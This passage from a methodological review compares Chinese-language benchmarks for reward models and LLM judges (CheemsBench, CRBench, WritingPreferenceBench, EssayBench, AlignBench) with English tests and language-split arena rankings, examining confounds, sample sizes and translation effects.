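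The table leaves out GPT-4o because the paper gives two sets of results for it, which differ on whether it does better on the real instructions or on the open-dataset questions.

CheemsRM is Wen and colleagues' own reward model. Its training data, called CheemsPreference, has about 3,300 questions with answers ranked by people and about 27,900 with answers ranked by GPT-4o. The team trained a reward model on the human rankings, then used it to filter out GPT-4o's less reliable judgements. They also balanced the data so that longer answers won about as often as shorter ones.

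Training a reward model on the human rankings alone gave accuracies of 85.2% and 82.3% on the two halves of CheemsBench. Training on GPT-4o's unfiltered rankings gave 77.8% and 74.3%, despite almost nine times as many pairs. Filtering and balancing GPT-4o's rankings raised these accuracies to 83.7% and 82.6%.

This is good evidence that human judgements are worth paying for, but CheemsRM also had an advantage on this benchmark, because its human training data followed the same annotation procedure and many of the answers came from the same models. A reward model can learn what these annotators look for, such as how they weigh caution against detail, without getting better at predicting what Chinese users in general prefer. On RewardBench, where it had no such advantage, CheemsRM scored slightly below the Skywork model.

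### Why Chinese may not explain the drop

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% on RewardBench and about 75% on CheemsBench. Wen and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that reward models have much room to improve in Chinese. They may be right, but the tests also differ in ways other than language.

One difference between RewardBench and CheemsBench is how their pairs of answers are built. RewardBench's tasks emphasise safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions, according to *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026). In such pairs, one answer often has a fault that a model can learn to spot. For CheemsBench, people rank five answers that models happened to give, so many of its pairs contain two decent answers. These are probably harder for a reward model to judge in any language.

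RewardBench has also become too easy to separate the best models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that as reward models' RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, their scores on newer tests did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. RM-Mistral-7B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 are almost 13 points apart on RewardBench but score nearly the same on CheemsBench.

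The most direct evidence that scores can fall sharply without a change of language comes from an updated version of the same Skywork model. It scored 94.3% on RewardBench but between 61.9% and 75.3% on six other tests in the same paper, none of them designed for Chinese. Some of these tests require the model to pick the best of several answers, so lower scores are to be expected. The updated model's accuracy on CheemsBench was 75.1% and 73.5%, near the top of that range.

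An experiment by Wen and colleagues also weakens the case that Chinese itself is the main obstacle. They trained reward models from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on different preference datasets and tested them on CheemsBench. The best English dataset, UltraFeedback, gave accuracies of 76.8% and 74.8%, while the best existing Chinese dataset, Huozi, gave 72.8% and 68.2%. Much of what a reward model learns from English preferences seems to carry over to Chinese, and the quality of the data may matter more than its language.

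A real language gap is still possible. To measure one, a tester would need the same pairs in both languages, with translations good enough to preserve the differences between the answers.

### Does a better score lead to better answers?

A test of reward models is useful only if it predicts how well they work in practice. Wen and colleagues checked this with 26 open reward models, using best-of-32 sampling. In this method, an assistant writes 32 answers to a question, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the tester measures how good that answer is.

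In the first of three tasks, Qwen2-72B-Instruct wrote one baseline answer and 32 other answers to each of 87 Chinese instructions that are not in CheemsBench. People marked whether each of the 32 was better than the baseline, so the team could calculate how often each reward model's pick beat the baseline. The other two tasks used the Chinese and English versions of MT-Bench. Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote the answers, and GPT-4o judged them.

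CheemsBench scores correlated more strongly with the results than did scores from RewardBench or RMB, another test of reward models. This held for all three tasks. Wen and colleagues also made a version of CheemsBench in which GPT-4o, rather than people, ranked the answers, and it predicted the results less well. On the English task, the Chinese benchmark predicted performance better than an English one did, which is another sign that the way a test is built matters at least as much as its language.

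With only 87 instructions, a reward model's win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the human task can't distinguish models with similar win rates. Picking the best of 32 answers also tests a reward model less severely than full training, where an assistant can gradually learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates, including kinds of answers that never appeared in the test.

In CheemsBench, the preferred answers are on average slightly shorter than the others, by about 16 characters in the open-dataset half and 9 in the other half, so a reward model can't do well just by favouring longer answers.

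### CRBench and its home advantage

CRBench, which accompanies the *COIG-P* preference dataset, has 1,040 pairs of answers in six domains. The researchers drew 5,000 pairs at random from COIG-P, where language models had already scored the answers and picked the winners. Three postgraduate students, each responsible for two domains, kept a pair if the question was clear and not sensitive, and the winning answer was correct and the one people would prefer. They stopped once they had more than 1,000 pairs.

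The students therefore checked the models' verdicts instead of ranking the answers themselves. If a student disagreed with a verdict, that pair of answers was left out, so CRBench contains no cases where people overruled the models. COIG-P's filter, which required the two answers' scores to differ by at least 2 points out of 10, had also removed most pairs that were close in quality.

| Model | Overall | Chat (129) | Logic (375) | Mathematics (274) | Code (101) | Role play (80) | Novels (81) |
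|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 96.1% | 88.3% | 72.6% | 98.0% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 74.1% | 86.8% | 74.7% | 61.7% | 92.1% | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| CRM | 69.7% | 79.1% | 69.6% | 66.8% | 92.1% | 43.8% | 63.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 65.9% | 86.8% | 61.3% | 61.7% | 90.1% | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 55.7% | 62.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 61.7% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 44.1% | 58.9% | 44.3% | 42.0% | 46.5% | 41.3% | 27.2% |

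Brackets give the number of pairs in each domain. Logic and mathematics make up 62% of the total, so the overall score mainly reflects whether a model can recognise correct reasoning. CRM, the COIG-P team's own reward model, has the best overall score of the dedicated reward models, but in role play it got 35 of 80 pairs right, no better than guessing. That role-play score is more useful than the overall one to a developer of a companion app.

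CRM probably benefits from the fact that the same team made the model, its training data and the benchmark. According to an earlier version of *COIG-P*, CRM trained on half of the dataset and the team kept the rest for testing. This should keep the exact test pairs out of training, but both halves have the same kinds of questions, answers from the same models, and verdicts from the same scorers. COIG-P also has about 11 pairs per question, so if the team split the data by pair rather than by question, CRM could have trained on other answers to the test questions. CRM's lead over RM-Mistral-7B is 3.8 points, about as much as chance could produce with 1,040 pairs.

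GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 have an advantage too, because they were among the eight models that scored COIG-P's answers. One of the eight, chosen at random for each question, scored its answers, so GPT-4o's scores probably determined the original preference for roughly one question in eight.

ArmoRM had the strangest result, 44.1%. Guessing would give about 50% and, with this many pairs, rarely less than 47%. On CheemsBench, ArmoRM's accuracy was 71.5% and 67.7%. Perhaps it rewards some feature of Chinese answers that COIG-P's scorers consistently marked down, but it seems just as plausible that the team ran it incorrectly. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B also did far worse here than on CheemsBench. Both benchmarks are in Chinese, so the language can't explain these gaps.

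*COIG-P* also includes a practical test. CRM and GPT-4o each selected training pairs from the answers to 1,000 questions, and the team trained an assistant on each selection. The assistant trained on CRM's selection scored 5.26 on AlignBench and the one trained on GPT-4o's scored 5.32, although GPT-4o had beaten CRM by 17 points on CRBench. The team suggests that the small number of questions limited the difference, and acknowledges that better selection scores don't necessarily lead to a better assistant.

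### When both answers are correct

In CRBench, the winning answer has to be correct, so a reward model can often pick it by spotting errors in the other answer. WritingPreferenceBench, by Ying and colleagues, is designed to prevent this. Its 600 Chinese and 1,200 English pairs of creative texts are intended to match in correctness, factual accuracy and length, so the texts in each pair should differ mostly in originality, style and emotional effect.

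Two writing instructors drafted short outlines for tasks in 51 categories, from apology letters and advertising slogans to martial arts fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full requests, which both instructors checked. Twenty models then wrote five texts for each request. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts because they had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the request.

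Eleven trained annotators, seven of whom worked on Chinese, scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A pair was included in the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different.

| Type of model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward models, average of 4 | 53.1% | 52.3% |
| General chat models as judges, average of 14 | 52.0% | 55.5% |
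| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, reasons first | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, reasons first | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reasons first | 73.3% | 81.8% |

The paper reports average scores across both languages of 52.7% for ordinary reward models, which output only a number, and 53.9% for the judge models. Both are barely better than guessing. The English average for ordinary reward models is a little doubtful, because the paper lists identical English scores for two different models in all eight groups of categories.

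Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect errors, and that judging style may require a model to reason before it decides. The first conclusion fits the results well, but the second depends heavily on one reasoning model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's main comparison is between this model's score of 81.8% and the average score of the ordinary reward models. The other two reasoning models scored much lower, and the 14-billion-parameter one did about as well in English as the best ordinary model, RM-Mistral-7B, which scored 62.6%. Among the judges, OpenAI's o3 reasons at length but scored only 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B may have succeeded because of its training data rather than its reasoning.

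The judges also differed in ways their average doesn't show. With 600 Chinese pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 46% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 62.7%, and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, at 62.5%, were clearly above that range, and o3 was clearly below it. This means o3 tended to prefer the texts that the Chinese annotators liked less, which would be more harmful in a reward model than choosing at random.

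The texts were matched less closely in length than the description suggests. In Chinese, the preferred texts were on average 28% longer than the others, and in English 73% longer, though the differences between the medians were much smaller. Choosing the longer text would probably have beaten guessing, which makes the poor results of most models more striking. The length difference may also have made the English half easier for models that score longer texts higher.

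Many of the Chinese pairs contain a good text and a clumsy one, so choosing between them isn't purely a matter of taste. The less preferred texts have a median score of 1, which the annotators' guidelines describe as formulaic, perhaps with awkward wording, and comparable to a middle-school essay. Most models still couldn't tell which text was better.

Ying and colleagues also report that models' accuracy varies widely by genre. On Chinese poetry, one ordinary reward model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%. But nearly all the poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the category probably has only 11 Chinese pairs, which would mean the two models got two and nine right. A sample this small shows very little about whether a model understands Chinese poetry.

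### Scoring essays one at a time

In *EssayBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) use pointwise grading and report much better agreement with people on Chinese writing. Their benchmark has 728 essay tasks in four genres taught in Chinese schools: argumentative, narrative, descriptive and expository. The judge model has no reference answer and scores each essay from 1 to 10 on a list of detailed questions. The questions cover six traits, arranged in levels from basic to advanced, and a trait counts three times as much as one on the level below.

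To check the scores, 14 annotators with a background in Chinese linguistics compared essays by seven models on 80 of the tasks. Three annotators judged each pair of essays, which gave 5,040 judgements. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.469 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gao and colleagues turned the judgements into rankings and used Spearman's coefficient to compare them with the judge models' rankings.

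| Judge | EssayBench's method | AlignBench's method, without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4o | 0.733 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.667 | 0.674 |

The detailed questions helped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o but not DeepSeek-V3. A longer list of criteria therefore seems to help only if the judge can handle it.

These correlations don't contradict the results from WritingPreferenceBench. Gao and colleagues left weak essays in, and the seven models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 40.5 out of 100 in the full benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 gave the better essay the higher score in 99% of comparisons between top-ranked and bottom-ranked essays, but in only 79% of comparisons between top-ranked and middling ones. GPT-4o did so in 66% of comparisons between top-ranked and middling essays.

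Gao and colleagues nevertheless chose GPT-4o to judge the full benchmark, partly because DeepSeek-R1 would have taken longer. The top seven of the 15 models GPT-4o ranked scored between 74.2 and 76.6, so it may well have put some of them in the wrong order.

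## How Chinese results compare with English-language evaluations

Developers who test a model in Chinese usually test it in English too, most often with MT-Bench, AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses all three to evaluate a new preference-training method. Like AlignBench, these tests estimate how much people would like a model's answers, but they differ from AlignBench in so many ways that a gap between a model's Chinese and English scores may have little to do with language.

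### The three English tests

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and every question has a follow-up. In the usual version, GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10.

AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn questions. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the evaluated model's score is its win rate. The baseline and the original judge are both the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge replies with a single letter, and AlpacaEval uses that letter's probability, so an answer preferred with 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a win. A later version corrects for length by estimating how much differences in length affected the verdicts, then calculating the win rate the model would have had if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

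Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, which an automatic process picked from Chatbot Arena conversations because they were difficult. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares the model's answer with the baseline's and gives one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. Version 2.0 has 750 prompts, some of them for creative writing, and uses newer baselines.

| | AlignBench | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
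|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 683, no follow-ups | 80, each with a follow-up | 805, no follow-ups | 500, no follow-ups |
| Reference answer | For every question | For mathematics, reasoning and coding | None | Written by the judge |
| Score | 1 to 10, with the reference worth 8 | 1 to 10, with no fixed point | Win rate against GPT-4 (November 2023) | Win rate against GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| Technical work | Half the score is mathematics and logic, with little code | Three of eight categories are mathematics, reasoning and coding | Mostly open-ended requests | Mostly technical requests |

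*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* suggests that Arena-Hard's technical prompts make judging more objective. In its experiments, GPT-4o compared answers from 15 models with a baseline's answers, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. The two verdicts conflicted for 50.7% of pairs on Arena-Hard and 58.3% on AlpacaEval. Single verdicts are therefore unreliable on both tests, though many of the errors should cancel out over hundreds of questions.

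### Why the order is easier to compare than the score

AlignBench counts a checked reference answer as an 8, so a 7 means that an answer is just below the reference. MT-Bench doesn't define a 7 this way. GPT-4 gave the faulty calculus solution described earlier a 7 with a prompt adapted from MT-Bench and a 3 with AlignBench's full prompt. The judge, answer and language were the same, so the four-point difference came from the scoring instructions alone.

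AlignBench's makers also made it harder by removing the half of the questions that three models answered best. Zheng and colleagues reported MT-Bench scores of 8.99 for GPT-4 and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. Slightly later versions scored 7.53 and 6.08 on AlignBench. These scores are not evidence that GPT-3.5 is better in English than GPT-4 is in Chinese, though that is possible.

The two models rank in the same order on both tests. Comparing rankings is more meaningful than comparing scores, because a judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't change the ranking. Win rates can also be compared by ranking, since a better model should beat the baseline more often, whichever baseline is used.

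Model rankings can still change for reasons other than language. A model that handles follow-ups badly loses marks on MT-Bench but not on AlignBench, and one that is weak at mathematics does worse on AlignBench than on AlpacaEval. Chance also matters, especially on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. If scores vary by 2.5 points from question to question, as in the earlier calculation for AlignBench, two equally good models could score almost 0.8 points apart on MT-Bench.

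There are three main ways to compare languages, and each leaves something other than language uncontrolled.

| Method | What it can show | What varies besides language |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests written in each language | Whether a model ranks as high among its rivals in Chinese as in English | Topics, difficulty, references, scoring rules and often the judge |
| One test translated into other languages | Whether a model does the same tasks as well in Chinese | Quality of the translation, the baseline's skill in each language and the judge's |
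| One arena split by the language of the question | Which models users prefer when they write in Chinese or English | Who votes, what they ask and how many votes each model gets |

### Separate tests in each language

*YuLan* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares YuLan, a 12-billion-parameter model from Renmin University of China, with the same four rivals on AlpacaEval and AlignBench. The AlpacaEval column gives YuLan's win rate against each rival, so a lower figure means a stronger rival.

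| Rival | YuLan's win rate on AlpacaEval (English) | Rival's AlignBench score | AlignBench language average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS | 57.06% | 3.46 | 4.67 |
| Baichuan-13B-Chat | 59.57% | 4.88 | 6.35 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 60.81% | 3.90 | 5.31 |
| InternLM-7B-Chat | 65.13% | 3.24 | 4.39 |

MOSS, a model from Fudan University, was the strongest rival in English but only third in Chinese. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models' alignment in the two languages is "quite different". They attribute Baichuan's lead over the other rivals in Chinese to its extensive use of human-annotated data.

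MOSS's leads in English of 2.5 points over Baichuan and 3.8 over ChatGLM could be due to chance. With 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.5. On AlignBench, Baichuan beat MOSS by 1.42 points, far more than chance would explain. The safest reading is that MOSS and Baichuan were about equally good in English and that Baichuan was much better in Chinese.

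AlignBench's emphasis on reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because the four rival models rank in the same order on the language average alone. But AlignBench also has harder questions and provides reference answers, so language may not fully explain the difference either.

A low Chinese score can also reflect a weakness in both languages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored far below Qwen3-235B-A22B on both AlignBench and Arena-Hard, so it was probably worse at answering open-ended questions in English too.

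*Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*, a larger comparison by Jiang, Li and Miao at the University of Hong Kong's business school, ranked 14 models in Chinese and 16 in English, using both human and model judges. Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4 did best in Chinese and GPT-4 Turbo in English.

HKU Business School's *Natural Language Proficiency Ranking (LLM-as-a-judge)* describes a part of the Chinese evaluation in which a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned for the purpose, compared the 14 models' answers in pairs. The tasks were general questions, content generation, acting out scenarios and role play. The Elo method turned the comparisons into ratings, which come fairly close to measuring preference.

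The overall Chinese result is less comparable to the English one because it also counts academic knowledge, safety and responsibility. A model could come first overall without writing the answers people like most. Exact ranks are also hard to compare because the number of models differs between the languages, and fifth of 14 isn't equivalent to fifth of 16. Both winners date from late 2023, so the result is weak evidence about today's models.

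### One test translated

m-ArenaHard is the main translated test. Its makers translated Arena-Hard's English prompts into 22 other languages, including Chinese. The first version has 500 prompts and the second 498.

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight small open models on several English tests and on m-ArenaHard v2.0 in four languages. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT judged every comparison. The table gives win rates, counting ties as half a win.

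| Model | AlpacaEval, English | Arena-Hard v2.0, English | m-ArenaHard v2.0, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78% | 50% | 57% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 54% | 15% | 23% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 44% | 13% | 20% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 28% | 4% | 14% |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | 15% | 2% | 12% |
| Apertus-8B | 9% | 2% | 13% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 1% | 0% | 7% |

The models rank in almost the same order in Chinese and English. Only Apertus and Tiny-Aya-Global swap places, and their Chinese results are too close to tell apart. This agreement is not very surprising, because the models range from very weak to fairly good, and such large differences in quality tend to appear in any language.

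The win rates alone can't show that Qwen3.5-9B is better in Chinese than in English, because the two versions use different baselines. The Chinese baseline was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, while the English baselines were OpenAI's o3-mini for hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. The English version also has about 250 more prompts.

Even when the baseline model is the same in every language, a win rate depends on how good that model is in each one. Against the same baseline, all eight models had higher win rates in Chinese than in Arabic, Polish or Ukrainian. EuroLLM-1.7B, for example, won 7% in Chinese and no more than 2% in each of the other three. Since every model did better in Chinese, a likely reason is that some of the baseline's Chinese answers were poor, or that the judge was worse at telling good Chinese answers from bad ones. Some models may also know Chinese better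 than the other three languages.

Comparing the gaps between models avoids some of this problem. The formula for arena ratings can convert win rates of p and q into a gap of

400 × log₁₀([p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]).

Olmo-3-7B leads Apertus-8B by about 350 points in English, where their win rates were 13% and 2%, but by only about 90 in Chinese, where their win rates were 20% and 13%. This fits their training, since Olmo's developers concentrated on English and Apertus's on many languages. The English gap is a rough estimate because Apertus's true win rate could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. Poor baseline answers could also have narrowed the Chinese gap by giving both models easy wins. Still, the change is large enough to suggest that Olmo loses more of its ability in Chinese than Apertus does.

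When Lushtaku and colleagues translated the judge's prompt into Chinese, no model's Chinese win rate changed by more than 2 percentage points, although *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* warns that results can change with the language of the prompt. The same model judged both times, so it could still favour English answers or understand Chinese less well.

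The judge also agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. On English arena votes, Gemma's agreement was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers themselves judged 200 conversations in French and English, their agreement with the original voters was only 0.2. Many of these comparisons were probably close, and voters' tastes differ.

### Chinese scores that share a name

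Two Chinese scores on m-ArenaHard may not be comparable with each other either. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) reports a Chinese win rate of 61.56% for a model after preference training, judged against the same model before that training. This is slightly higher than the 57% for Qwen3.5-9B, but it shows only that the training helped, not how the model would do against Gemini. The same method scored 61.34% in Indonesian and 64.30% in Korean, which means that the model's answers improved slightly more in Korean than in Chinese, not that they were better in Korean.

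*Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) compared models against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. GPT-4o's win rate against Qwen was 61.2%, and Llama 3.3's was only 13.2%, even though Llama was judging its own answers. These are averages over English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, so a reader can't tell how either model did in Chinese. Qwen is probably harder to beat in Chinese than in the other languages, in which case the averages would overstate how often other models beat it in Chinese.

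Judges also vary between papers. *mR3* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini for m-ArenaHard v2.0, while the benchmark's original evaluation used GPT-4o. Readers comparing two papers therefore have to check the version, baseline and judge, as they do with AlignBench.

Some evaluations also change the judge's instructions between languages. *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) ran AlpacaEval in Chinese, Korean and Swahili with a prompt that told the judge to take account of answers in the wrong language, but kept the original prompt for English. The change is sensible because a user who writes in Chinese usually wants a reply in Chinese. However, a lower Chinese score may then come partly from the model switching to English, a problem that English questions seldom reveal. Testers could report how often this happens separately from the quality of the other answers.

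A cleaner comparison would use the same prompts in English and Chinese, with the same baseline and judge, and bilingual people would check a sample of the verdicts. People would also need to rate the baseline's answers in both languages to determine how much of the difference in win rate between languages comes from the baseline.

### One arena split by language

An arena avoids translation because people write their own questions. If it records the language of each conversation, it can fit separate ratings to the Chinese and English votes.

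Arena's overall text ranking combines votes from all languages, so it doesn't show how well a model answers in Chinese. According to IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon still led that ranking in the week of 23–29 November 2026, and Kimi K3 was still the top model from a Chinese developer, in 22nd place. Qwen 3.8 Max was 26th and Kimi K3.1 Pro 27th.

English probably makes up most of the data in multilingual preference evaluations. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) used about 23,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, of which 58% were in English. In *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that search the web, English made up 58.3% of the data, Russian 11.8% and Chinese 7.0%.

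If 7% of the votes in the overall ranking came from Chinese conversations, and Chinese users rated a model 50 points higher than everyone else did, its overall rating would rise by only about 3.5 points. That is less than Kimi K3's 4-point margin of error, so the overall ranking could hide a large advantage in Chinese.

Separate rankings would reveal such an advantage but would be based on far fewer votes. About 3,160 of Kimi K3's 45,111 votes would be Chinese, which gives a margin of error of about ±12 points (using the formula 680 / √n). Gemini 4 Carbon has 4,255 votes in total, so it would have about 300 Chinese votes and a margin of ±39 points. Its overall lead over Kimi K3 is also 39 points, so even if it had the same lead in Chinese, there would be too few votes to confirm it.

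An arena's Chinese and English ratings aren't on the same scale. Votes determine only the gaps between models, and the arena's operators set the overall level of the ratings. A model rated 1500 in Chinese and 1480 in English is therefore not necessarily better in Chinese. As with a translated test, the useful comparison is whether its lead over the same models is larger or smaller in Chinese than in English.

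Some evidence suggests that model rankings change with language. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models were not in the top group in Arena's ranking for Chinese conversations, although they did well in more technical arenas. But people who write in Chinese may also ask about different things. If they ask for less help with code, a model that is good at programming will rank lower in Chinese even if it writes excellent Chinese.

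An arena could reduce this problem by comparing only similar requests, such as Chinese and English requests to write a letter, but that would leave even fewer votes for each model. Conversations that mix languages also complicate the comparison. In *Search Arena*, more than 11% of prompts used more than one language, a larger share than Chinese had. The choice of which language to count them under could affect a ranking based on few votes.

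Judge models could supply more verdicts, but they are not yet precise enough to measure small differences between models. Lushtaku and colleagues estimated ratings for 20 models using a judge instead of voters, with an average error of 54 points. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* adjusted its judges' scores separately for each language. For Czech, which had only 217 prompts, this increased the average error from about 81 points to 103. Both errors are much larger than the gap between first and 22nd place in Arena's overall ranking.

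### When a translated question becomes a different task

Translated tests are attractive because they are meant to keep the task the same in both languages. Translation largely preserves the task in a mathematics problem, but it may change what other requests involve.

A Chinese user might ask for a *qiyan jueju*, a traditional quatrain, to congratulate a friend on a new home. Each of the four lines needs seven characters. The second and fourth lines have to rhyme, and the syllables should follow a set pattern of tones. A good poem might also hint at the friend's good fortune through an image such as swallows nesting under the eaves.

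A translator could turn a Chinese request for a quatrain with seven characters per line into "Write a classical Chinese-style quatrain for my friend's new home." English has no tones to arrange, and seven English words per line would not produce the same rhythm as seven Chinese characters. A model could write a warm, graceful poem in English yet be unable to write a correct quatrain in Chinese, so a score for the English poem would measure a different skill.

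The problem also occurs in the other direction, which matters more for m-ArenaHard because its prompts were originally in English. If a user asks for a limerick about their boss, most English speakers expect five lines with a familiar rhythm and rhyme. A model answering in Chinese has to choose between imitating that form and writing comic verse that Chinese readers would recognise. Judges might disagree about whether to reward the closer imitation or the funnier poem. Humour about a boss may also need to be gentler in a Chinese office, depending on who will read it.

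### The case for each kind of question

Questions originally written in Chinese can test things that disappear in translation, such as riddles about characters, puns and the right word for a cousin. They can also cover situations that English speakers rarely ask about, such as messaging a child's class group on WeChat or doing the paperwork to move a household registration to another city. A translated English test will contain few requests like these, even if the translation is good.

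Some evidence suggests that text written directly in a language is better than translated text. In *MEDAL* (2025), a model generated dialogues in several languages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared them with dialogues translated from English. It rated the untranslated dialogues more natural and better suited to the culture in most languages, but in Spanish it often rated the two about equally. Since a model wrote the dialogues and another judged them, this result only indirectly supports using questions written by people.

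In *The Bitter Lesson*, original Chinese exam questions matched arena rankings more closely than translated ones did, but a translated mathematics test matched them more closely than either.

Translated benchmarks are most useful for measuring what a model loses by switching languages. If a model can plan a budget in English but makes mistakes with the same budget in Chinese, the developer has a specific problem to fix. Tests written separately in each language can't show this, because the Chinese budget might be harder. Reward model comparisons have the same problem, since a lower score on CheemsBench than on RewardBench could come from harder pairs of answers rather than from Chinese.

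Translation would also work for much of AlignBench. Only 58 of its 683 questions are in the category for Chinese language, culture and history. Some questions in other categories depend on Chinese customs or wording, but the bead puzzle, the calculus problem and many requests for advice would make sense in English. A tester could translate those questions, have native speakers check that the task is the same in both versions, and run them in both languages. The results would show how well a model's general abilities carry over from one language to the other. Tasks such as writing a quatrain would be left out, because they are not equivalent in Chinese and English.

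For the remaining questions, such as those that call for a polite refusal, a tester could write one realistic situation for each culture and ask local people to rank the answers. The rankings could show whether a model satisfies people in each language better than its rivals do, which is probably what a company choosing a model for both markets needs to know. Because the two groups of raters would apply different standards, the results could not show that a model is exactly as polite in Chinese as in English.
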